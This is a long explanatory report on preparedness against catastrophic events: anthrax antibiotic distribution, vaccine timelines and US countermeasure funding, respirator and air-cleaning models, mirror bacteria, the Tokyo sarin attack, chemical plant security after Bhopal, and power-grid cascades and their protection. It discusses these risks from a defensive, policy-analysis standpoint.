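In 2003 Lawrence Wein, David Craft and Edward Kaplan modeled the release of a kilogram of anthrax over a city of 11 million. In their model, about 123,000 people died under the response plans of the time, but only about 1,000 died if the city had taken precautions, according to Scientific American. The main precaution was to distribute antibiotics before any attack, according to CIDRAP's *Advance distribution of antibiotics called key to combating anthrax attack*. Wein and his colleagues also wanted emergency responders vaccinated in advance, so that an attack wouldn't leave the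 city short of responders.

Officials can't tell at first who has inhaled spores, so they may have to offer antibiotics to everyone. Reaching 11 million people in two days means serving about 230,000 an hour, day and night. With 200 distribution sites, each would have to serve a person roughly every three seconds. Letting one person pick up antibiotics for a whole household would help a lot. Keeping antibiotics at home would remove the need to line up, though some people would take them for a cold or let them expire.

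*Modeling the Logistics of Response to Anthrax Bioterrorism* finds that better surveillance can significantly reduce deaths, but only where the community can dispense antibiotics fast enough. Deaths in that model also depend on how many unexposed people seek treatment and whether patients finish their pills. In other models, starting a campaign late causes more deaths than running it slowly.

*An Ounce of Prevention is a Ton of Work* (Blank, Moskin and Zucker, 2003) describes how New York City's health department responded to anthrax cases or spores six times in 2001. Planners had been working on protocols since early 1999. Staff saved time by asking only the medical questions that affected the prescription and by giving each task its own station. But these operations served people connected with particular sites, a much smaller job than treating a city.

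### What 100 days allows

Researchers have to invent a countermeasure for an unlisted pathogen after the outbreak begins. The 100 Days Mission is the goal of having a vaccine within 100 days of recognizing a serious threat. The 2022 US biodefense strategy adopted that goal and added a second, which is to have enough doses for the whole population within 30 days of approval. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about three times as long as the 100-day goal allows, and scientists have failed for decades to make an HIV vaccine.

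Even complete success could come too late. If infections double every three days, they double 33 times in 100 days, which turns one case into 8.6 billion, more than the world's population. That number depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Infections double every | Infections from one case after 100 days | After 130 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Everyone | Everyone |
| 5 days | 1 million | 67 million |
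| 7 days | 20,000 | 390,000 |
| 10 days | 1,000 | 8,200 |

Response times are also measured from when officials recognize the threat, which may be long after the first infection. If a million people already have a pathogen whose cases double every three days, it would reach everyone in the world in about 39 more days. For pandemic influenza, a much more familiar virus, the government aims to have finished vaccine within 12 weeks of declaring a pandemic. At the same doubling rate, a single case would double 28 times in those 12 weeks and grow to about 270 million infections.

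Real epidemics slow down sooner than this. COVID-19 vaccines took far longer than 100 days but still saved millions of lives, because other measures had kept most people uninfected until then. A fast vaccine program therefore helps a great deal if something else slows the spread, but does almost nothing against a very fast pathogen that spreads unchecked.

### US programs in 2026

ASPR estimates that federal medical countermeasure programs need $66.9 billion from 2025 through 2029, and that they will be $33.5 billion short if funding stays at the level the president proposed for 2026. ASPR says Congress has never provided enough to meet every requirement. It deliberately left competing uses of the money out of the estimate, which comes from the agencies that would receive the funding. Congress gave the stockpile $1.0 billion for 2026 rather than the $750 million in the plan, so the real gap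 is somewhat smaller.

About 65% of the estimated need is for emerging diseases and for technologies that would work against several threats. The largest items for particular threats are $15.65 billion for pandemic influenza and $4.46 billion for drug-resistant microbes. The plan has $2.26 billion for smallpox alone and $1.42 billion for the other emerging virus families it covers. The office that develops late-stage countermeasures currently can't buy products against emerging diseases unless they also fall under an official threat, influenza or a multi-threat program.

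For 2027 the president has requested $938 million for the stockpile and $654 million for the development office, down from $1,050 million, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*. These cuts are smaller than they look because salaries are moving to a separate budget line, which accounts for about $105 million of the development office's decrease. In August 2025 the health department also ended 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can redesign quickly for a new virus.

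The most worrying cuts in the request, at least for anthrax, are to the workforce. The request would eliminate the Hospital Preparedness Program and federal funding for the Medical Reserve Corps, which has more than 260,000 volunteers in about 717 local units. A city would need people like these to hand out antibiotics. Maintaining the stockpile while cutting these programs would reduce spending on the part of the response that is the bottleneck in the anthrax models.

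### How barriers multiply

A respirator's protection factor is the ratio of particles outside it to particles inside. At a factor of 100, the wearer inhales 1% of the particles in the surrounding air. A respirator that also filters exhaled air reduces what an infected wearer releases. If an infected person and someone nearby both wear one, and the factor is 100 in each direction, the second person's exposure falls 10,000-fold, whatever the virus.

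Elastomeric respirators, which have a reusable rubber-like facepiece and replaceable filters, can reach that level. At $50 each, 40 million of them would cost $2 billion, a little less than ASPR's five-year estimate for smallpox. That number would cover most estimates of how many Americans must leave home to keep power, water, food and hospitals running. Stored respirators also deteriorate. Patel and colleagues give typical shelf lives of two to five years for the filters and five to ten for the facepieces.

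Many existing models would give only half of this protection because they have a valve that lets exhaled air out unfiltered. Manufacturers had no major valveless models before 2020. The US stockpile piloted a program to buy and distribute valveless models in 2021, but Patel and colleagues found no evidence of a large reserve.

### RAND's fast scenario

Patel and colleagues use what they call the fast scenario to ask whether barriers could keep society running until a vaccine arrived. In this scenario, a new airborne pathogen spreads before symptoms appear and kills everyone it infects. The goal is to keep at least half of about 16 million vital workers uninfected for 130 days while everyone else stays home.

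If one vital worker is infected at the start and infections double every 3.43 days, half the workforce is infected by day 79. An attack that infected 1,000 workers at once would bring that forward to about day 44. To delay that point to day 130 when starting from a single case, the country would have to lengthen the doubling time to about 5.7 days.

The figure of 3.43 days comes from the Chinese province of Hubei just after Wuhan locked down in January 2020. Assuming it holds for 79 days is pessimistic, since the lockdown soon brought the real outbreak under control and Wuhan reopened after 76 days. But the imagined pathogen is much more contagious than the virus in Wuhan.

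To set requirements for workplaces, Patel and colleagues use a version of the Wells-Riley model, a standard way of estimating infection risk in shared air. It assumes that particles mix evenly through a room and reach a steady level, at which people add them as fast as ventilation and other processes remove them. To keep a worker from inhaling an infectious dose,

P_in × P_out × λ ≥ (d × I × r × b × t) / x

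P_in and P_out are the protection factors for inhaled and exhaled air, and λ is the rate at which the room's air is cleaned, in equivalent air changes per hour. A rate of one removes about 63% of airborne particles in an hour. On the other side, d is the number of people per cubic meter, I is the share of them who are infectious, and r is the number of viable particles each infectious person sheds per hour. A worker breathes a volume b of air per hour and works for t hours, and x is the number of particles that causes an infection.

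RAND's target of 2.5 equivalent air changes per hour comes from the case of an emergency responder who spends 100 hours in crowded rooms with one infectious person for every 10 cubic meters of air. The responder breathes one cubic meter an hour, each infectious person sheds 10,000 viable particles an hour, and a single particle can infect. The right-hand side is then 100,000. Respirators with a protection factor of 200 in each direction provide a factor of 40,000, and air cleaning has to supply the remaining factor of 2.5.

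The target depends heavily on the respirators.

| Protection factor, inhaled air | Protection factor, exhaled air | Air changes needed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 200 | 1 (unfiltered valve) | 500 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 |

Ten air changes an hour is difficult but possible in many buildings. Five hundred is out of the question.

The target is also a little too lenient. If workers inhale one infectious particle on average and the number varies at random, about 63% of them will inhale at least one, which misses the goal of protecting half. Cutting the risk to 50% would take about 3.6 air changes, and cutting it to 10% would take about 24. Patel and colleagues set the target for very exposed jobs, though, so most vital workers would face a lower risk.

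The equipment would be cheap by the standards of national defense. Sixteen million respirators would cost $400 million, or $800 million if the government wanted them within a year. Ten million portable filters would add between $500 million and $1 billion. The same money would buy about a tenth of the influenza preparations in ASPR's five-year plan.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The protection factor of 200 comes from tests in which people wore respirators while simulating work. US regulators assume a factor of only 10 for the same type, because they want a figure that about 95% of properly trained wearers will achieve on the job. The two numbers measure different things, but the table shows what happens to the plan if the lower one is closer to the truth. The factor of 200 for exhaled air is an assumption based on the result for inhaled air.

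Brief lapses also greatly reduce a respirator's protection. If someone takes off a respirator with a protection factor of 200 for five minutes of an eight-hour shift, they inhale about twice as many particles in those five minutes as in the rest of the shift, and the effective protection factor drops to about 65. RAND's calculation assumes that workers never take off their respirators indoors and that they eat and sleep elsewhere.

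Field trials have mostly tested weaker equipment on milder diseases. In 2020 and 2021, researchers promoted ordinary masks in a randomized trial of 600 villages in Bangladesh. The share of people wearing one properly rose from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic COVID-19 infections fell by about 9%. The trial is better evidence of how many people wear masks when someone hands them out and encourages their use than of the protection from a good respirator worn constantly, which could be greater than 9%.

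Researchers studying air cleaning have usually measured germs in the air instead of illness. Patel and colleagues discuss a homemade filter, built around a household fan, that delivers about 1,200 cubic meters of clean air an hour for about $70. In a Cambridge hospital in 2021, researchers found the coronavirus in the air of a COVID-19 ward when portable filters were off but not when they were running. The researchers didn't show that the filters reduced the number of people who caught the virus.

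Far-UVC lamps have cut airborne bacteria by more than 98% in a room-sized test chamber. But people in real buildings move between rooms and can infect each other where there are no lamps. A randomized trial of an older kind of germicidal ultraviolet light in four Australian nursing homes found no statistically significant reduction in respiratory infections on its main measure.

A much better test is feasible. Patel and colleagues suggest giving some isolated military bases respirators, clean air and strict rules, and comparing their rates of ordinary respiratory infections with those at unprotected bases. If colds and influenza still spread through the protected bases, the equipment would fail against a more contagious pathogen. Low infection rates would be less conclusive, because the pathogen in the fast scenario is far more contagious than influenza.

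### When the environment itself infects

Respirators and isolation work well against a contagious disease because the danger comes from other people. In RAND's saturating scenario, people are instead exposed through outdoor air. The pathogen multiplies in soil and water, and within a year it is as common in that air as natural bacteria are now.

The main reason to take this question seriously is mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical bacteria made of mirror-image molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognize them, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. Developing a vaccine or drug would probably require major scientific advances, so Patel and colleagues assume that neither will be available for at least a year.

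They estimate that outdoor air would contain an average of 10,000 of the bacteria per cubic meter during that year. A person who breathes one cubic meter an hour would inhale about 88 million of them. If a single bacterium can cause infection, each person needs an average protection factor of about 100 million, half a million times what the respirators in the fast scenario provide.

Their solution is a sealed building designed to keep pathogens out, the reverse of a high-security laboratory. Fans push air in through two high-grade filters in a row, and the higher pressure inside makes air leak outward. Workers wear respirators in the main space and take them off only in smaller filtered tents. In theory, the main space alone has a protection factor of 200 million.

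That factor assumes no outside air leaks in. If air equal to 0.1% of the building's volume leaked in every hour, the factor would drop to about 2,000. Wind, doors and temperature differences can cause leaks. Research at Los Alamos in the 1970s also suggested that filters in a row protect less well than multiplying their separate effects would predict.

Protecting people who work outdoors may be even harder. By the report's formula, vital workers who spend four hours a day outside need suits with a protection factor of about 15 million. The report prints 43.8 million for this case, but that is the formula's result for twelve hours. No respirator that filters outside air is likely to reach either figure. A sealed suit with its own air supply might, but Patel and colleagues have no measurements of how such suits perform in practice. A worker in a suit with a protection factor of one million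 could spend only about 16 minutes a day outside.

These requirements are uncertain because the organism's properties are uncertain. If it took 1,000 bacteria to infect someone instead of one, the necessary protection would fall from 100 million-fold to about 100,000-fold. Lower concentrations outdoors would reduce it further. Even so, the country would have to shelter about 340 million people, keep their food and water clean, and grow more food while crops were dying. Finland and Switzerland have civil-defense shelters for most of their residents, but the two countries together have only about 0.2% of the world's population.

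Patel and colleagues, who don't claim to have solved the problem, recommend a six-month research project costing tens of millions of dollars, followed by prototypes. They think stockpiling all the materials in advance is probably infeasible. It would be far easier not to create mirror bacteria, as the scientists who publicized the danger in December 2024 urged. In this case, preventing attempts has a clear advantage over any barrier people now know how to build.

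### Swift governments and willing publics

In RAND's fast scenario, a nearly ideal response means that officials recognize the danger after the first death and act immediately, only vital workers meet people from other households, and those workers miss work only if they are ill or dead.

The United States didn't come close to this during COVID-19. Hospitals ran short of respirators in early 2020. Health officials first told the public not to wear masks, partly to save them for medical staff, and reversed that advice in April. Health agencies were slow to accept how readily the virus spread through the air, which delayed attention to ventilation.

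Some governments did much better. Patel and colleagues cite China, New Zealand and Singapore as the closest real examples of the restrictions they have in mind. China required some workers to live at their factories so they couldn't bring the virus in. New Zealand kept the virus almost entirely out for long periods, helped by being an island that could close its borders. Both kept up strict controls for well over 130 days, so countries can maintain the necessary discipline. It is much less clear that a large country with open internal borders and divided authority could start as quickly.

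If a disease killed nearly everyone who caught it, fear might make people more careful, but it could also keep them away from work. If 30% of vital workers stayed home out of fear or to care for relatives, the country could lose only 29% of those still working, instead of half, before falling below RAND's threshold. Power companies and hospitals would need to persuade their staff in advance that the equipment works, which is another reason to run the trial on military bases.

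Near-universal respirator use matters most among infectious people, who may not know they are infectious. If one in 20 of them doesn't wear a respirator, the average protection factor for exhaled air drops from 200 to about 18. The most exposed workplaces would then need about 27 air changes an hour instead of 2.5. Air cleaners that are already running protect people regardless of who refuses to wear a respirator, but a building that relied on air cleaners alone would need 100,000 air changes an hour to meet the same standard.

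## Whether defenses against chemical releases can act in time

A chemical release gives defenders much less time than an outbreak does. A nerve agent can injure people within minutes, so the detectors, antidotes and trained staff that might save them have to be nearby already. This makes coverage harder against chemicals than against contagious disease. Each subway station needs its own gas detector, for example, while sewage monitoring in one city can reveal an epidemic that began in another.

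However, a single release usually does much less harm, because the amount released limits the damage. A defender who can't protect every station can still lessen the worst-case harm by reducing the quantity of dangerous chemicals that anyone could release.

### The Tokyo subway in 1995

On March 20, 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on three Tokyo subway lines during the morning rush hour. *Voices of victims, their families and the bereaved* (2020), from Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, reports 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured, based on the number of victims who received relief payments. Jiji Press' *Ex-ER Doctor Recalls Fear Treating Victims in 1995 Sarin Attack* gives a more recent count of 14 dead and over 6,000 injured.

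*The Tokyo Subway Sarin Attack* (Okumura, Suzuki and colleagues, 1998) reconstructs the city's response. Tetsu Okumura was an emergency physician at St. Luke's International Hospital, which treated about 640 victims on the day of the attack. The article and the Jiji Press account show how long it took anyone to understand what had happened.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 8:00 | Cult members release the sarin |
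| 8:09 | The fire department receives the first emergency call |
| 8:16 | St. Luke's hears that there has been an explosion |
| By about 9:00 | Calls have come from 15 stations, but dispatchers don't yet see a common cause |
| About 10:00 | The fire department names the wrong chemical |
| About 11:00 | The police identify sarin |

Hospitals learned of the police finding from television news. Doctors at St. Luke's hadn't recognized the symptoms. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Luck Played Role in Aid for Victims*, they learned how to treat them when a doctor telephoned from Matsumoto, where sarin had poisoned people nine months earlier.

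Many victims also carried sarin with them. Nobody decontaminated people at the stations, and ambulance crews wore ordinary work clothes and drove with the windows shut. Of the 1,364 emergency medical technicians who responded, 135 developed symptoms, probably from sarin evaporating off the victims' clothing. Ambulances and minivans took 688 people to hospitals, and more than 4,000 others went on foot, by taxi or in private cars.

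Most UK guidance assumed that crews would decontaminate casualties at the scene and then take them to the hospital, according to *Preparedness of emergency departments in northwest England for managing chemical incidents*. That assumption would have failed in Tokyo. If most patients bring themselves in, each hospital needs its own decontamination area, protective suits and good ventilation. The second part of *The Tokyo subway sarin attack* (1998), which covers the response at St. Luke's, recommends all three.

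Legal restrictions caused some of the delay in Tokyo. Japanese law required specially trained technicians to get a doctor's permission before helping patients breathe, and they had lost radio contact with the doctor at the control center. Okumura and colleagues think that more patients might have survived under looser rules, though they warn that poorly prepared staff can do harm by inserting breathing tubes. Better rules and joint drills are attractive because they improve the response at every station at once.

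Okumura and colleagues note that the sarin was diluted and a pure form would have been more catastrophic, so the relatively low death toll isn't good evidence that the defenses worked.

### Antidotes stored nearby

The US national stockpile delivers most of its medicines within 12 hours, which is far too slow to treat nerve agent poisoning. The government therefore keeps antidotes around the country through a program called CHEMPACK. According to ASPR's *CHEMPACK Program*, there are 1,974 containers, mostly in hospitals and fire stations, and more than 90% of the population is within an hour of one. State and local officials can open them without asking the federal government.

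A container designed for ambulance crews can treat up to 454 people, and one designed for hospitals can treat up to 1,000. The containers nationwide could treat between 900,000 and 2 million patients, but only the nearest ones would be useful in an attack. Treating 6,000 people, about the number injured in Tokyo, would take six hospital containers or 14 ambulance containers, although people with mild symptoms might not need the drugs.

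The program's one-hour standard is also hard to reconcile with ASPR's own statement that patients need the antidotes within minutes. FEMA, the US disaster agency, warns that most jurisdictions lack effective logistics plans for CHEMPACK, which could delay the antidotes further. In Tokyo, people who touched the liquid died almost instantly, according to the Los Angeles Times, so a container an hour away could not have saved them. But Okumura and colleagues report that some patients whom crews had judged mild cases got worse on the way to the hospital. CHEMPACK could do much more for such patients than for those closest to a release.

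The antidotes work even if nobody knows which nerve agent is involved, so a mistake like the Tokyo fire department's would matter less. They also treat poisoning by organophosphate pesticides, which affect the body in a similar way, but they don't counteract chlorine or many other industrial gases.

CHEMPACK probably won't get much denser. A new site can get a container only if another site returns one, according to *CHEMPACK Essentials Training* (2024), a presentation from the tribal health organization NPAIHB. Hospitals can't easily fill the gaps themselves. The antidotes are expensive, expire at different times and are in very short supply at most hospitals, according to *PHEP CHEMPACK* from Nevada's public health agency, DPBH.

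### Detectors and false alarms

After the Tokyo attack, US national laboratories developed PROTECT, a warning system for subways and other large indoor spaces. It combines chemical detectors with cameras, a model of how the gas would spread and planned responses. In a 2001 exercise, it cut the response time from an estimated 31 minutes to five, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne System Protects Against Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (2022). According to Sandia National Laboratories, the Tokyo attack affected several stations in less than ten minutes. A five-minute response might therefore let an operator stop the trains before they carried the poison much farther.

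The laboratory that reported this result also helped develop PROTECT, and one exercise can't show how staff would perform on an ordinary day years later. Several large subway systems already use PROTECT, though.

Every added detector brings more false alarms. American Security Today reports that some cleaning products can set detectors off because they share a physical property with a dangerous chemical. Suppose an operator puts two detectors in each of 100 stations, and each detector gives one false alarm every five years. The operator would have 40 false alarms a year, and 80 after equipping another 100 stations the same way. Staff can check the cameras to see whether people are collapsing, which Argonne gives as one reason for PROTECT's accuracy. But they have to look quickly, and they may become less careful after dozens of false alarms.

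A false alarm can also injure passengers in a mass evacuation or make them lose trust in the system, says Trina Vian, who led a study of the New York subway at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory (MIT, 2025). Her team therefore looked for "low-regret" responses, which do little harm if the alarm is false. Extra air filtration, for example, disrupts a station much less than an evacuation. If the first response causes little disruption, the operator can make detectors more sensitive and act before anyone is certain of a release.

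Between 2019 and 2024, the team tested 16 kinds of sensor and several ways to contain a release, including air filters, air curtains and a fine water mist that pulls particles out of the air, an idea from coal mining. To compare combinations of these measures, they released harmless particles tagged with DNA barcodes, a different one for each batch. New York's transit agency planned to use the results when extending PROTECT to more stations in 2026. The tests are less informative about gases, which don't always behave like particles.

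Ordinary particle filters let most gases through, so a building also needs a material that captures the chemical, such as activated carbon. No single material captures every gas equally well. Building managers can also control where the air goes. In field tests at a large US airport terminal in June 2000, adjusting the ventilation and choosing good evacuation routes significantly reduced expected casualties, according to the Chemical and Biological National Security Program's *PROTECT factsheet*.

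AI might help operators tell real alarms from false ones, but there is little public evidence about chemicals in particular. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026), a research agenda for RAND based on five expert workshops, says that AI can improve detection, decision-making and crisis response, but can also help states and other groups develop more sophisticated weapons. RAND's summary of the paper discusses all four kinds of weapon together, with no separate finding for chemicals. The newsletter writer osint4cbrne argues in *Mind the Chemical Gap* that AI safety tests mostly neglect chemical weapons and don't test detection at all.

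### Bhopal and the size of the stock

The worst chemical releases can come from industrial plants as well as weapons. Shortly after midnight on December 3, 1984, more than 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas used to make pesticides, began escaping from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. About 3,800 people died immediately, according to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005). Estimates of deaths in the first few days run as high as 10,000, and a reported 15,000 to 20,000 people died prematurely over the next two decades. The Indian government reported that the gas had reached more than half a million people.

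Distance from the plant made a great difference. *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1* cites a model in which the concentration was more than 25 parts per million in the worst-hit areas and less than 1 where effects were mild. Most of those who died immediately lived in a poor settlement next to the plant. The local hospitals were soon overwhelmed, and, as in Tokyo, staff didn't know exactly what had poisoned their patients.

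Bhopal's immediate death toll was more than 270 times Tokyo's, largely because the plant held a large amount of the chemical close to people's homes. Even if Bhopal killed 20,000 people, that would be less than 0.3% of the reported deaths from COVID-19.

The plant had several layers of protection, but they failed at the same time. Its managers had turned off a device for neutralizing escaping gas three weeks earlier. A system for burning off gas had been out of action for three months, and workers had drained the coolant from the storage tank's refrigeration unit to use elsewhere in the plant. All three failures probably happened because the plant was losing money and its owners wanted to sell it.

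### Why smaller stocks protect against every attacker

A company can avoid depending on all those layers by storing less of the chemical. If deaths at Bhopal had been proportional to the amount released, a plant with four tons instead of 40 would have killed about 380 people immediately rather than 3,800.

Smaller stocks also help regardless of who or what causes the release. Union Carbide blamed sabotage for the Bhopal disaster, though Broughton says numerous independent sources have disputed this. A smaller tank would have limited the deaths whatever the cause. Reducing stocks is an unusually strong form of broad defense because it doesn't depend on an alarm or on guessing the attacker correctly.

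Avoiding large stores of methyl isocyanate was practical at the time. Large German and Japanese companies wouldn't keep it in large tanks, according to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*. The Bhopal plant at first imported small quantities, until the company decided to make the chemical on site to compete on cost.

Reducing stocks may move some of the danger onto roads and railways, because a factory with a smaller tank may need more frequent deliveries. A substitute chemical may cost more or have hazards of its own. Neither measure would have stopped Aum Shinrikyo, which made its own sarin. But both limit what an attacker can do with existing industrial stocks, which would probably cause the largest chemical disasters.

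US policy is moving away from requiring such changes. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule that made some plants look for safer technologies and chemicals. In February 2026 it proposed removing most of those requirements for existing refineries and chemical plants but still requiring companies to evaluate alternatives for new processes, according to Haynes Boone's *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules*. The law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later that year, according to its summary, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*.

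The EPA argues that the earlier rules were working, citing a fall in reportable accidents from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, according to Mondaq's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements*. Everyday safety improved, but the number of accidents is a poor measure of the risk of rare, catastrophic releases. A release on the scale of Bhopal would add only one to the count, and the figures don't measure how much a saboteur could release.

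### US security rules since 2023

From 2007 to 2023, the United States regulated security at its most dangerous chemical plants through the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). The program classified about 3,200 of about 45,000 facilities with hazardous chemicals as high-risk, according to GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026). The high-risk facilities had to meet 18 security standards, and federal inspectors were supposed to visit them every two years. The classification depended mainly on the quantity and concentration of chemicals on site, so the program gave companies a reason to store less.

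The program's legal authority expired on July 28, 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). In September 2026 GAO described the program as discontinued. Companies now decide for themselves how much security they need. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran CFATS, can't inspect them, require improvements or collect the information needed to identify the high-risk sites.

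CISA still offers voluntary help through a program called ChemLock, but the agency's active chemical security staff fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in 2025, and it cut most of its on-site assessments. A voluntary program also leaves gaps in coverage, because the companies that take security least seriously may be the least likely to ask for help.

Nobody has measured how much the lapse has increased the risk. CISA told GAO in June 2026 that it hadn't assessed how the lapse affected the industry's security. But the potential harm is large. DHS estimates that more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a facility that uses high-risk chemicals. It also estimates that weaponizing those chemicals could cause harm ranging from deaths inside a plant to the equivalent of a nuclear explosion.

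Agency officials and the companies GAO interviewed were most worried about losing the program that checked employees and visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies can't search themselves. When CFATS expired, the program was continuously checking about 500,000 people for about $500,000 a year. It had found people on the watchlist, though such checks can't detect an insider whom the authorities don't already suspect.

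GAO recommended that CISA offer voluntary checks and ask Congress for new authority if necessary. CISA officials raised concerns about privacy and about not knowing how many facilities would sign up. DHS rejected the recommendation, even though CISA officials had told GAO that the lack of checks posed significant risks.

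## Whether infrastructure can be hardened or restored fast enough

A power cut usually kills more slowly than a nerve agent, so defenders who fail to prevent a power cut may still have time to prevent most of the deaths. How many they can prevent depends on how much of the grid fails and how soon power returns.

### How outages kill

In February 2021 a winter storm froze power plants and gas equipment in Texas. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, many of them for days. The state health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, about two-thirds of them from cold. Others died of carbon monoxide poisoning, in fires, or when existing illnesses got worse. The count includes road accidents, most of which the outage didn't cause, but estimates based on excess deaths are as high as about 700.

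Other services failed along with the power. About half of all Texans had problems with their water supply because pipes froze and treatment plants lost electricity. Some gas facilities also lost electricity, which left power plants with even less fuel.

Many more people lost power when the grid failed across mainland Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, but the weather was mild and most had power again within a day. At least seven people died, three of them from carbon monoxide produced by emergency generators, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. Spain had about 147 more deaths than expected over three days, though the uncertainty range was 35 fewer to 330 more. The length of an outage and the weather during it seem to affect the number of deaths more than how many people lose power.

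Backup power makes the length of an outage matter even more. Suppose people depend on breathing machines at home with batteries that last eight hours. Preventing half of all 12-hour outages would halve the danger to them, while restoring power in six hours instead of 12 would nearly eliminate it. But shortening an outage from four weeks to three would do little for people whose batteries ran out on the first day. A hospital's fuel tank and a town's water tower also usually last hours or days rather than weeks.

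### Why a grid can survive one failure but not three

Grid operators generally follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep meeting all demand after losing any one component. Suppose three identical lines carry 90 megawatts (MW) to a city, 30 on each, and each line can carry 50. If one fails, the other two carry 45 each and nobody loses power. If two fail, all 90 MW shifts to the last line, which overheats and shuts down too, so the city loses all power even though the original damage left one line intact.

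Operators can stop such a cascading failure by deliberately cutting off some customers, which is called load shedding. If they shed 40 MW quickly enough, the last line can still supply the other 50 MW. The Texas grid operator shed load in 2021 and later said the grid had been less than five minutes from a total collapse that could have lasted weeks.

A grid can also pass the N-1 test and still collapse when a single line fails. The usual version of the test checks the flows after the grid has settled, but they can swing well above those levels first. In an example from *Dynamically induced cascading failures in power grids* (2017), a simulated grid passes the usual test for the loss of a particular line. But when that line fails, another overloads about a second later, and eventually the whole grid disconnects.

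Some components matter much more than others. In *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017) simulated cascades in the grid of the United States and southern Canada, which has more than 100,000 transmission lines. They used 46 snapshots of the grid from different years, seasons and levels of demand, and started each simulation by removing three lines. In one case, three failures grew to 254. The same damage could cause a large cascade under some conditions and none under others.

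Only 10.8% of the connections in the network ever failed directly during these cascades, and about 2% of all connections accounted for 85% of the direct failures, so upgrading a small part of the grid could prevent many cascades. However, the simulations represented unplanned events such as storm damage and operating errors. They don't show how well the upgraded grid would withstand an attacker who chose which connections to disable. The vulnerable connections also varied with conditions, and very few were vulnerable in every snapshot.

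The same seems to be true of substations, where lines meet and transformers change the voltage. In 2014 newspapers reported that a US federal study had found that losing a small number of critical substations at once could black out much of the country. That year regulators told grid companies to identify their most critical substations and plan how to protect them. Protecting a short list of substations is affordable, but an attacker who learned which ones were on it would need to disable only a few to cause a large blackout.

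### How the Iberian grid collapsed

The blackout in Spain and Portugal was an accident, but it shows how little time operators may have. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reconstructs the blackout second by second.

| Time on April 28, 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 MW disconnect in southern Spain |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects |
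| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The plants disconnected because the voltage was too high. Some of them had been helping to hold it down, so losing them pushed it higher and caused more plants to disconnect. Many plants also had protective settings that broke the rules or didn't suit the needs of the grid. These settings were meant to protect individual plants, but they helped bring down the whole system.

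Automatic load shedding started, but it couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage. It may even have made the problem worse, because voltage tends to rise on lines that carry less power. Spain also had equipment for lowering the voltage, but people had to switch it on by hand. About 42% of that equipment's capacity was still off at 12:32, and there wasn't time to connect it.

Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates Spain's transmission grid, concluded that events in the 2025 blackout had far exceeded the N-1 criterion, which requires a grid to withstand the loss of any one component. The company had an interest in saying so, but ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) also attributes the blackout to a combination of many factors. The N-1 criterion offers little protection when a shared condition, such as high voltage, makes many components disconnect at once.

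Outside Spain and Portugal, only a small area of France had a significant disturbance, probably because the lines connecting the two countries to the rest of Europe shut off so quickly. Islanding, in which part of a grid runs separately from the rest, can keep a failure from spreading, but the island has to balance its own supply and demand, which Spain and Portugal couldn't do.

### Protecting a network from an informed attacker

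Defenders can't protect every line, so they need a way to choose. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, treat the choice as a game with three moves. The defender protects some components, the attacker sees this and destroys some of the others, and the operator then reroutes whatever still works to keep losses low. In symbols, the defender solves

min over w, max over x, min over y of C(y)

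Here w is the protection plan, x is the attack, y is how the operator runs what remains, and C is the resulting cost, including the cost of unmet demand. For each protection plan, the defender finds the attack that causes the highest cost even after the best possible rerouting, then chooses the plan for which that cost is lowest.

Suppose a town needs 100 units of water an hour. One route consists of pipes A and B, laid end to end, and can carry 80 units. The other is a single pipe, C, which can carry 50. The attacker can cut two pipes but cannot cut a protected one.

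| Protected pipes | Worst attack | Water delivered | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A and C | 0 | 100 |
| A | B and C | 0 | 100 |
| C | A and B | 50 | 50 |
| A and C | B | 50 | 50 |
| A and B | C | 80 | 20 |

If the town can afford to protect only one pipe, it should choose C, but if it can afford two, it should choose A and B and leave C exposed. Brown and colleagues object to the common practice of ranking assets by priority and protecting them in order, because the best plan for a larger budget may include none of the assets in the best plan for a smaller one.

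They also tested the method on a standard model grid with 69 power lines. If attackers could cut four lines, the worst attack on the undefended grid cost $915,023 an hour. Protecting the best eight lines reduced the worst loss by 54%, to $421,028. Only two of those eight lines were among the attackers' original four targets. Protecting all four of those targets and the best four other lines left a worst loss of $538,192, about 28% more than under the best plan.

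In the model, protecting 12% of the lines more than halved the worst loss, which supports the case for hardening. But the model assumes the operator reroutes power perfectly after the attack. Operators in Spain and Portugal had only seconds to respond, so a real attack that set off a cascade could do much more damage than the model predicts.

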